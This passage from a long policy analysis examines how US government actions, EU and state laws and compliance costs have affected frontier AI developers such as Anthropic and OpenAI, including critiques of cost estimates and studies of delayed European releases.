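No letter or legal threat to OpenAI is public, so there is no proof that the company would have refused the government if not for the order against Anthropic. But that order had withdrawn Anthropic's best models only two weeks before OpenAI gave its answer, and it would be strange if nobody at OpenAI had considered that.

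### Licensing without a licensing law

Several writers concluded from the two cases that the US now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. The journalist Lee (2026) wrote on 29 June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that OpenAI's case answered the question of whether the government was merely singling out Anthropic. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, developed the argument in August and returned to it in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare.

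Conner argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority, because it sets the standards for powerful models, decides who may use them early, and decides when companies may release them. Congress never voted for such a system. In Conner's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but a "voluntary" process stops being voluntary when the government has just punished a company that displeased it. Conner also fears that an administration working in secret could favour one company by approving its model and holding back a competitor's. Conner concedes, however, that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

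The executive order's disclaimer states only that this section of the order doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. Commerce issued its directive ten days later under a different law, so the directive didn't break the order's terms, though it may have gone against their spirit.

The term "de facto" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI waited for approval that no known law required, whereas Anthropic faced a licence requirement under a statute, though whether the statute reaches that far is disputed. Two cases don't prove that there is a permanent system, but Kessler came close to confirming one in July. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew that it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers who come forward knowing this do so voluntarily only in a limited sense.

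### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, only the participating companies know the details. The institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

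The last of these questions could become a conflict between laws. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model in the summer, and the AI Act lets the Commission demand access for its evaluations. If the framework forbids such sharing before the American review ends, a developer might be unable to satisfy both the American government and the British or European authorities. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework forbids it.

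It makes sense for the government to keep its test questions secret, because a published benchmark could tell attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. That doesn't justify hiding how long a review may take, who makes the decision, or what a company can do if it disagrees. Without this information, a small developer that might soon have a covered model can't prepare for a review.

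### Compared with written rules

Developers could read California's S.B. 53 before it took effect, and they had years to prepare for the AI Act's enforcement powers. The June directive took effect on receipt, had no end date, and came with no published criteria that Anthropic could have met in advance. It required little paperwork, since Anthropic had one letter to answer. But it immediately removed a product from the market, which the state laws' reports, audits and fines don't do.

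Under European law, the Commission can take similar interim measures, but only in response to an apparent breach of a published law. Commerce decided without a review by other departments, and Kessler said the law didn't require one for this kind of letter.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. After the models returned, it still asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The request is partly self-interested, because a company that the government has already singled out gains most from equal treatment. Kessler told the hearing that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

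The directive restricted who could use two finished models, and neither Anthropic nor the government has said that any training run paused. But it affected development more directly than most rules do, because it also locked out Anthropic's foreign employees. Until 26 June, a Canadian engineer at the company could not legally use Mythos 5, even to study its weaknesses. The letter of that date restored such employees' access to Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. Some of Anthropic's researchers therefore lost their best tools for between two and three weeks, and others spent part of that time building the new classifier. Anthropic hasn't said whether this delayed its next model.

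## What compliance costs in money and staff

Anthropic lost sales and working time because of the June directive but had hardly any paperwork to do. Published estimates of compliance costs mostly count paperwork, meaning the hours and fees a company spends on following a rule. Most cover ordinary businesses. Two are for developers of very large models, and both are based on draft rules rather than final ones.

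### Where the 17% figure comes from

Critics of the AI Act often say that it adds 17% to the cost of developing AI. The figure comes from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study estimates the cost of five requirements that the Commission was planning for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that now includes software for sorting job applicants. It doesn't cover the rules for general-purpose models, which came later.

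The study starts with an imaginary AI system that cost €170,000 to build, roughly the price of a customised business tool at the time. Renda and colleagues divided each requirement into tasks such as checking data, filling in forms and holding meetings, then estimated how many minutes each would take, helped by standard tables from the German government. The total came to 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. They then added €18,300 for extra data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time employee.

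| Requirement | Yearly cost for one €170,000 system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Providing information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000 |

The total is a yearly cost divided by a one-off development cost, so it isn't quite a share of development costs. It also applies only to a company that does none of this work already. The study assumes that IT companies, the best prepared, were already doing half of it, which would reduce their figure to about 8.6%. It projected that the average across all industries would fall to 11% by 2025. Both reductions depend on an assumed maximum saving of 50%, which nobody had measured.

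The study's figure also excludes outside lawyers and consultants, and the cost of a late market launch. The study counts certification separately, at €16,800 to €23,000 for a system that an outside body has to examine. A company that started from nothing and needed a certificate could therefore pay well over 17%.

The Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry US think tank, used the study to reach a much more alarming total. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced the result for the centre and put the cost for a small or mid-sized company with one high-risk system at up to €400,000.

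The €31 billion equals 17% of the study's higher forecast of European AI investment from 2021 to 2025, which totals about €182 billion. Applying 17% to all investment would be right only if every AI system in Europe were high-risk and every company were unprepared. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk and allowed for companies' existing practices. Their own estimates for the same five years add up to €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

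CEPS, the think tank that led the study, published a response, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It called the €31 billion estimate a gross exaggeration, which seems fair, but its criticism of the €400,000 estimate was less fair. CEPS complained that the centre had probably just added the cost of setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for meeting the rules), at most €330,000, to a year's maintenance at €71,400. But the study also adds these two costs, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no such system. Mueller's figure is close to the top of that range.

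Later writers lost most of the conditions attached to the 17%:

- DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice about the study from 2021, already had "17% of total AI investment costs" in its headline.
- Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply "as much as 17%" to the development costs of affected AI projects. This is close to the original, but they also apply the €400,000 to "AI systems and models", although the study priced only systems.
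- Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write that compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, without mentioning that the estimate was for high-risk systems.

The €31 billion figure has also stayed in use. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, has the same number in its headline, though it may come from a different calculation.

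The 17% figure gives absurd results for a frontier developer. The study treats a more expensive system as several €170,000 units, each with its own compliance work. A $1 billion model would count as about 5,000 units, and its developer would need nearly 2,000 full-time employees to comply with five requirements. The method is reasonable for an average business tool, but documenting a billion-dollar model doesn't take 5,000 times as long as documenting a €170,000 system.

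The Act does not yet impose most of these costs, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later. The proposal text from the Council of the European Union lists other simplifications, including more testing in real-world conditions and in supervised "sandboxes", which the Commission expects to benefit industries such as carmaking. Apart from the move to a single supervisor, these simplifications would save frontier developers little.

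### An estimate for the largest models

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, is much more relevant to frontier developers. It estimates what it would cost to comply with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, and compares this with the investment needed to build each model. The estimates are based on public data, expert interviews and the costs of similar procedures in other industries.

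The estimate has three parts. A team of five, three in operations and law and two in research, would spend three months on additional internal tests, or a little over five months for the largest models. Outside evaluators would also test the model. Documentation and a quality management system would cost a flat €360,000.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of investment |
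|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The third column is the sum of the components that The Future Society gives. A model that cost $1 billion falls between the last two rows, so its estimated compliance cost would be a little over €1 million, or roughly 0.1% of the model's cost. Applying the headline range of 0.07% to 1.34% to that model would give $0.7 million to $13.4 million. The top of that range is far too high on The Future Society's own method, because the 1.34% figure is for a model that cost €61 million.

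Some of the assumptions make the cost look high. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, including about €425,000 a year per researcher, taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. It also charged each model for a whole quality management system, although a company can use one system for all its models. That part of the estimate, €330,000 of the €360,000, comes from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Supporters and critics of the Act have therefore both relied on the Commission's early cost estimates.

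The percentages look low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips and other hardware. If OpenAI had spread that price over four models, GPT-4's percentage would rise from 0.22% to about 0.7%. The Future Society defended its choice by noting that developers often have to buy the chips before they can train such a model. That justifies counting the purchase as an investment, but not charging all of it to one model.

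The Future Society was also arguing for a policy, and used its result to recommend stricter binding rules for models above 10^24 operations. This doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but a company lawyer would probably have chosen different assumptions.

The estimate needs updating, mainly because Article 28b never became law in that form. The final Act and its Code of Practice require work that the three parts don't cover, such as reporting incidents, monitoring models after release and protecting their weights. The Future Society also left out the cost of answering a regulator's questions. And in 2023 no company had trained a model above 10^26 operations, so the bottom row of the table was an extrapolation.

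All this suggests that the true cost is higher, perhaps several times higher. But even if the estimate were twenty times too low, complying would cost about €28 million for the largest model in the table, or 1.4% of the investment in it. That cost alone would be very unlikely to stop a company from building the model.

### What American officials estimated

California had economists estimate the cost of new rules under its consumer privacy act. The rules require many businesses to assess the risks of their data processing and to let people opt out of some automated decisions. They cover retailers and lenders as well as technology companies.

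After asking people in industry, the economists estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, a blend of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768 per business. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000. Including cybersecurity audits and other changes, they estimated a total of about $3.4 billion for the state in the first year. They expected most of the rules to cost 15% to 30% as much in later years.

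The estimate assumes that businesses do the work themselves at average wages. Hiring a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour would raise the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760. Even that is a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and the main expense would be the time of highly paid researchers. The privacy analysis also has little bearing on S.B. 53, which requires safety documents from a handful of companies.

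The Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's executive order on AI that would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to it every quarter. The department estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. With 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time.

Three trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, replied that 5,000 hours was much too low. They had an interest in a higher number, but they may well have been right, because engineers, security staff and lawyers have to agree on the text of each quarterly report on a frontier model.

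Official estimates of compliance costs have a poor record, with some too low and others too high. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them and found that 76 didn't convert hours of work into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often rely on the judgment of individual staff, and hardly anyone checks the estimates once a rule is in force.

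### Language models as cost estimators

One policy analyst tried to get better estimates by prompting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to the two California privacy rules and the Commerce Department's proposal. The analyst asked each model how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in each year after that.

Cost estimates based on the models' answers were much higher than the official figures. For risk assessments, the ten-year cost based on Claude's and Grok's answers was about ten times the official one. For automated decisions, Grok's upper estimate was more than six times California's. ChatGPT's estimates were more moderate but still above the official figures, mostly because they included more work in later years.

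The analyst concluded that agencies may systematically underestimate costs. The test is weak evidence for this, because nobody had records of the hours that real companies spent and so could not tell whether the models' or the officials' estimates were closer. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence, because all of them were probably trained on the same law-firm articles and consultants' brochures, written by people who earn money when compliance looks difficult.

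The analyst's dollar totals also conflict with California's estimates. The analyst puts California's ten-year cost for risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion. But California expected about $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which adds up to less than $800 million over ten years. The totals are unusable, though the ratios could still be right if the same mistake affects both sides of the comparison.

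Language models could help more with a narrower job, such as listing the tasks a rule creates. People in a company could then check the list and record the time they spend on those tasks. Their records would be better evidence of compliance costs than estimates from simulated compliance officers, however many were simulated.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing to go public is a useful source because a company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250 pages.

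Besides regulation, those pages cover the difficulty of keeping staff, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI harms humanity. The page count is also a bad measure of regulatory cost because lawyers have good reason to mention every risk that shareholders might later complain about.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Spending on compliance, such as hiring people to write a safety framework, can't do much to reduce that risk because it depends on how officials react to the company's opinions.

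A government decision can reduce a developer's sales, a cost that an estimate of compliance hours would leave out. The Pentagon, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In its S-1 filing, the company warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

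Nolan also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This cost could be huge, but Anthropic would face it even if no government had ever regulated AI, because it comes from the technology.

Anthropic's legal form makes it harder to separate its regulatory costs from its other costs. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against responsible AI development and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Some of its safety spending therefore follows from its own charter.

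Anthropic's S-1 filing makes it easier to judge whether the company can afford to comply. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its money on hand at $131 billion. The Future Society's range of compliance costs for a billion-dollar model tops out at $13.4 million, which is an overstatement. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than two hours.

### Routine costs and maximum fines

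Fines could be much larger than routine costs. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the AI Act's maximum fine for breaching the rules on general-purpose models, 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. The DSA's maximum of 6% would be $3 billion. Yew and colleagues cite the AI Act's highest maximum, 7%, which applies to banned practices and would be $3.5 billion.

If this developer released five $1 billion models a year and spent $13.4 million on compliance for each, it would spend $67 million a year, or 0.13% of its revenue. The maximum fine under the 3% rule is more than 22 times its compliance spending.

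Fines are usually far below the maximum, but even a small chance of a very large fine can justify a lot of spending. If extra work lowered the chance of a $1.5 billion fine by one percentage point, it would be worth $15 million to the company, more than the compliance cost of one model in this example.

Lawyers have a good argument for advising companies to do more than the law clearly requires, especially where its meaning is disputed. Some compliance spending protects companies in case a regulator interprets the law more strictly than they do. Clearer guidance could reduce that spending without removing any legal duties.

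State penalties create a much weaker incentive. Lowering the chance of a $1 million fine by one percentage point is worth $10,000, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a good lawyer's time. The bigger financial threat in the United States is a lawsuit under consumer-protection law. If X's estimate for its Ofcom request is representative, answering one broad demand for information, even before a lawsuit, can cost more than The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a model.

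### Why small companies pay more

Many compliance costs are fixed, or nearly so. A company has to read the law, set up procedures and pay for an audit whether it has ten employees or ten thousand. For companies that need a new quality management system, Renda and colleagues add a fixed cost to a variable cost that grows with the number of employees. The table applies this formula to a company's first year with one high-risk product. The result for ten employees is a new calculation using the same formula.

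| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,000–401,000 | €2,600–4,000 |

The smallest company spends more than six times as much per employee on compliance as the largest. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the cost figures come largely from one expert and the study assumed that half of the set-up and audit costs were fixed. But smaller companies almost certainly spend more per employee. They also buy more outside legal advice, which the study excludes, so the real gap may be wider. Some companies told the researchers that they might avoid regulated products altogether.

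The Future Society's estimates for general-purpose models follow the same pattern. The largest model's compliance cost is less than twice the smallest's, but as a share of investment it is only about one-nineteenth as large.

California, New York and Illinois use a revenue threshold to exempt smaller developers from the fullest duties, which would take a larger share of their revenue. If those duties cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%.

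A revenue threshold can exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model. The EU uses a compute threshold instead, which tracks risk more closely but gives no relief to a developer with a large model and few customers. The difference is smaller in practice because models that reach the EU's threshold are expensive to develop. The Future Society estimates that a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations required an investment of about €234 million in 2023, and a company that can raise that much can probably afford a compliance team. Training has since become cheaper, however, so the threshold may gradually cover companies with much less money.

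### Adding up the costs of many rules

Marino and Lane argue that the 17% would be higher for AI systems sold around the world, because they must comply with several countries' rules. This is true when the rules require different work. But Renda and colleagues expected companies with experience of data rules such as the GDPR to spend less on complying with the AI Act, because they had already done some of the work. An additional law can therefore cost much less than the first, as the American frontier laws illustrate.

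In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson examine costs for each organisation and leave the wider economy for later. That order seems right, because an economy-wide total depends on how many systems a law covers and how much of the required work companies already do. The €31 billion figure was wrong on both counts.

Some economists have tried to measure the accumulated burden of all regulation, often by counting words such as "must" and "shall" in legal texts and comparing the totals with growth in different industries. Some of this research finds that accumulated rules slow growth considerably. Critics object that a word count gives a trivial duty the same weight as an expensive one and leaves out the benefits of rules. Governments may also regulate an industry more because it is in trouble, in which case the rules didn't cause the slow growth.

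This method would work especially badly for frontier AI law. A word count would include the ten framework topics three times, because all three state laws cover them, and it would have left out the June directive entirely.

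## Whether regulation has slowed frontier AI

Compliance costs are too small to stop frontier developers from building models, though rules could still slow them down. There is no public example of a law delaying the training or the first release of a frontier model. But EU laws, mainly the GDPR and the DMA, have kept some AI products out of Europe for months.

### Training

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026, and neither attributed its delay to a law. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. It wants time to better protect the models' weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as people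 intend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

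Regulators may have had some influence on these decisions. The AI Office had been questioning Anthropic about risk assessment and security for weeks when the company announced its delay, and a company being questioned has an extra reason to be careful. OpenAI's pause is harder to attribute to regulators, because it came before the AI Office could fine anyone and after an incident that would have alarmed even an unregulated company.

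Laws about data affect training most directly. In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether X could lawfully use Europeans' public posts to train Grok, as Slaughter and May reported. Meta had paused similar plans in June 2024, after the same regulator intervened, and went ahead about a year later. Neither case seems to have stopped a training run. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, three months after the Irish inquiry began, and Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, before it started training on Europeans' posts. Losing the posts may have made the models slightly worse at things like Portuguese slang without delaying them.

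### First release

A few releases were delayed or withdrawn in 2026, but none because of a written AI law. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for at least 12 days at the government's request. Anthropic withdrew two released models for up to 19 days because of an export-control order. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also chosen to pause the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers are better at catching misuse, which has delayed some launches.

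This absence of examples is fairly informative. Apple and Meta usually blame European regulation publicly when they hold back a product in Europe, and opponents of the AI Act or California's S.B. 53 would be eager to cite a flagship model that either law had delayed everywhere. But a short delay, such as an extra week for lawyers to finish a model report, could easily go unnoticed outside the company. Anthropic, which campaigns for regulation, would also have little reason to complain about a delay.

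Two launch dates in August 2025 also suggest that complying with the AI Act was not a serious obstacle. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market got two more years to comply, so a developer worried about the duties had a good reason to release before then. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The models may not have been ready sooner, or the extra time may not have been worth a rush, but if compliance were a serious obstacle, one would expect at least one of the companies to have launched a week earlier.

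### The pace of releases

Frontier developers didn't release models more slowly after the new laws took effect. Green's *The Governance Crisis* lists four flagship models released in the 25 days between 17 November and 11 December 2025: Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Earlier that year, before the AI Act's duties applied, the same four companies took 37 days (17 February to 25 March) to release Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

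California's law took effect in January 2026. According to Green, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February, its second major model in less than two weeks. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within 17 days of each other.

These numbers rule out a collapse, but they can't show how fast developers would have moved without the laws. Both windows from 2025 were unusually busy, and companies decide for themselves what to call a new model, so a count treats small and large upgrades alike. Many other things also changed at the same time. If AI assistance and more computing power doubled the speed of development while regulation reduced it by 5%, outsiders would see a 90% increase and have no way to detect the reduction.

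The usual way to measure a law's effect, comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't, hardly works here because nearly every frontier developer does business in both the EU and California. Companies also knew the rules in advance, so any slowdown could have started before the laws applied. The Code of Practice came out in July 2025, and Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53 that September.

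### Late arrivals in Europe

The evidence on local availability is much better. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's availability in the EU and UK with its release in the US and used public sources to judge the reason for any gap.

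Researchers who examined 375 model releases found that 11% came late to the EU or never came, compared with 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. There were 68 cases in all, apparently with the EU and UK counted separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. The researchers tentatively name regulation as the main cause of 56 cases, and attribute nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Those 56 cases are about 7.5% of the 750 possible (375 models in two markets).

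The GDPR caused most of the delays, especially through its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video were affected more than text models. The UK has had fewer delays under nearly the same data protection law. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If they are right, the EU could reduce delays by answering developers' questions sooner, without changing the GDPR.

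Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*, stresses that the researchers found no strong evidence of delays from the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that the Act caused no delays, because its duties for these models covered only ten months of the study period and nobody could enforce them during that time. The study also measures delays against the American release date, so it can't detect a model that was released late everywhere.

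A count of releases exaggerates how much Europeans missed, because an obscure variant of Llama counts as much as a flagship model. The researchers therefore also looked at whichever model ranked highest on a capability index at the time. Users in the UK never had to wait for a top-ranked model. Users in the EU waited once, in 2024, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though European programmers could build on the model from the first day.

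Delays have also become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. The researchers suggest that American national security restrictions may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier AI from Europeans. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, summarised the study as showing that EU data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". That overstates the findings, because the researchers measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them.

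### The best-known cases

The table covers products as well as models, so it includes most of Apple's and Meta's disputes with EU and Irish regulators, even though Apple isn't a frontier developer.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Law blamed | Regulators' position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | GDPR, raised by the regulator | Ireland's Data Protection Commission said Google hadn't given it enough information |
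| Meta AI assistant | April 2024 (wide launch) | March 2025, text only | 11 months | GDPR | The Irish commission had asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts yet |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Withheld | Open-ended | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly the GDPR | No regulator had banned them |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA | The Commission said Apple was disabling competition |
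| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | No specific law | No ban |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | DMA | The Commission refused to repeal the DMA |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 | No date as of August 2026 | Open-ended | DMA | The Commission said nothing in the DMA prevented a launch |

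In June 2024, Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) for delaying the European release of Apple Intelligence, its first set of AI features, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief, called this a "stunning" declaration that Apple was disabling competition, PocketGamer.biz reported. In September 2025, Apple asked the EU to repeal the law, citing delays to features such as live translation. A Commission spokesman replied that there was "absolutely no intention" of doing so, according to Fortune (2025).

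The most detailed example is the 2026 dispute over Siri AI, a rebuilt version of Apple's voice assistant. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Apple to give rival assistants access to the iPhone on equal terms. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that equal access would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps, and that attackers could hijack one. It offered to build an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features safely. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

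Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, described the same proposal as a request for an 18-month exemption. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because the law does not ban new products. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, discussed the dispute on 30 June, but Siri AI remained blocked. In August, the Commission published its own answers to common questions about the case, which *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found differed considerably from Apple's account.

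Regnier is right that the DMA doesn't forbid Siri AI. But if launching a product creates an immediate duty to open it to competitors, a company has good reason to hesitate, so Apple is also right that the product would be on European iPhones if the DMA didn't exist. Whether Apple's security worries justify 18 months is a technical question that outsiders can't answer without seeing the proposals.

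Regnier pointed out that Siri AI runs on Google's technology. Europeans can use a Google model in Google's own apps, so they have access to the underlying capability but lack a convenient way to use frontier AI on their phones.

### Other explanations for the delays

Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a late product, so it makes sense to check for other possible causes.

Missing translations explain very little of the difference in availability shown in the table. Google left Ireland out when it launched Bard, although the chatbot worked in English and was available in Britain. Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and Vision Pro headsets, so a lack of language support would not explain its absence from other Apple devices there.

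Computing capacity is a more plausible explanation for Sora, because generating video takes a lot of it. A January 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025), published when Sora was still unavailable in the EU and UK, blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape". But a company short of chips has to limit where it launches, and might well start by leaving out the places that require the most legal work, in which case both explanations would be partly true. Capacity explains Siri AI less well. iPhones far outnumber Macs, so leaving them out would save more capacity, but Apple singled out the EU's iPhones and iPads while planning to serve most of the world.

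The products that Apple withheld closely match the DMA's coverage. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the law, but not those of the Mac or the Vision Pro. Apple also kept Siri AI off its watches in the EU, because they need a paired iPhone. The DMA can't explain every delay, though. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) reports that users in China have to wait for Siri AI too. China has its own rules for generative AI.

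The remaining explanation is bargaining. Critics think Apple is using the delay to put pressure on the EU, and Nicolas (2026), in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, found the wording of its announcement unusually sharp. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* gives a less dramatic account, in which Apple doesn't want to take existing features away from Europeans but is willing to hold back new ones that it would have to share. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a real inability to comply yet. Apple is probably delaying for both reasons, and its delays are better evidence that the DMA affects launches than that compliance is impossible.

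In June 2024, Meta said it wouldn't launch its AI assistant in Europe because, without Europeans' posts, it could offer them only a second-rate one. In March 2025 it launched Meta AI there with a model that it said hadn't trained on EU users' data. The regulator's request was therefore a reason to offer a somewhat worse assistant in 2024, but Meta chose not to offer one at all.

### What the GDPR did to smaller firms

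Nobody has measured how the AI Act affects innovation, but economists have had years to study the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Three studies are especially relevant.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would reduce overall app use by about a third in the long run. The drop in new apps is more worrying than the exits, because exits can include unused apps, and nobody can tell in advance which new apps will be hits.

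*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the European ones had 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less money in the average deal. These are short-run effects, and some investors may only have delayed investing for a few months to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law.

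*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. The paper calculates that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the price of data, which matches the figure Mario Draghi cited in 2025. Part of the 26% difference was intended, because the GDPR is supposed to make companies keep less personal data.

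These studies make a strong case that a broad digital law can hurt small companies, but there are good reasons to doubt that it would hurt frontier developers in the same way. OpenAI can spread fixed compliance costs over billions of dollars in revenue, which a two-person app studio can't do. OpenAI also has well over 100 million users in Europe, so it can't leave that market with as little loss as the studio could. Two of the three studies also compare European firms with American ones, and nearly all the Western frontier developers are American. GovAI's count is more direct evidence about frontier developers. It found that 89% of their models reached the EU on time under the same GDPR.

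The studies could understate the problem in one respect, because a language model learns from huge amounts of text full of information about people, while an app such as a flashlight can work without collecting personal data. A European start-up that hopes to build a frontier model has much more in common with the firms in these studies than OpenAI does. The GDPR results are therefore more relevant to whether Europe will have many frontier developers than to how quickly existing ones make progress.

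### The case for slowing down on purpose

By late 2026, many of the people who build frontier models wanted the ability to slow their development, whereas the discussion above treats delay as something to avoid.

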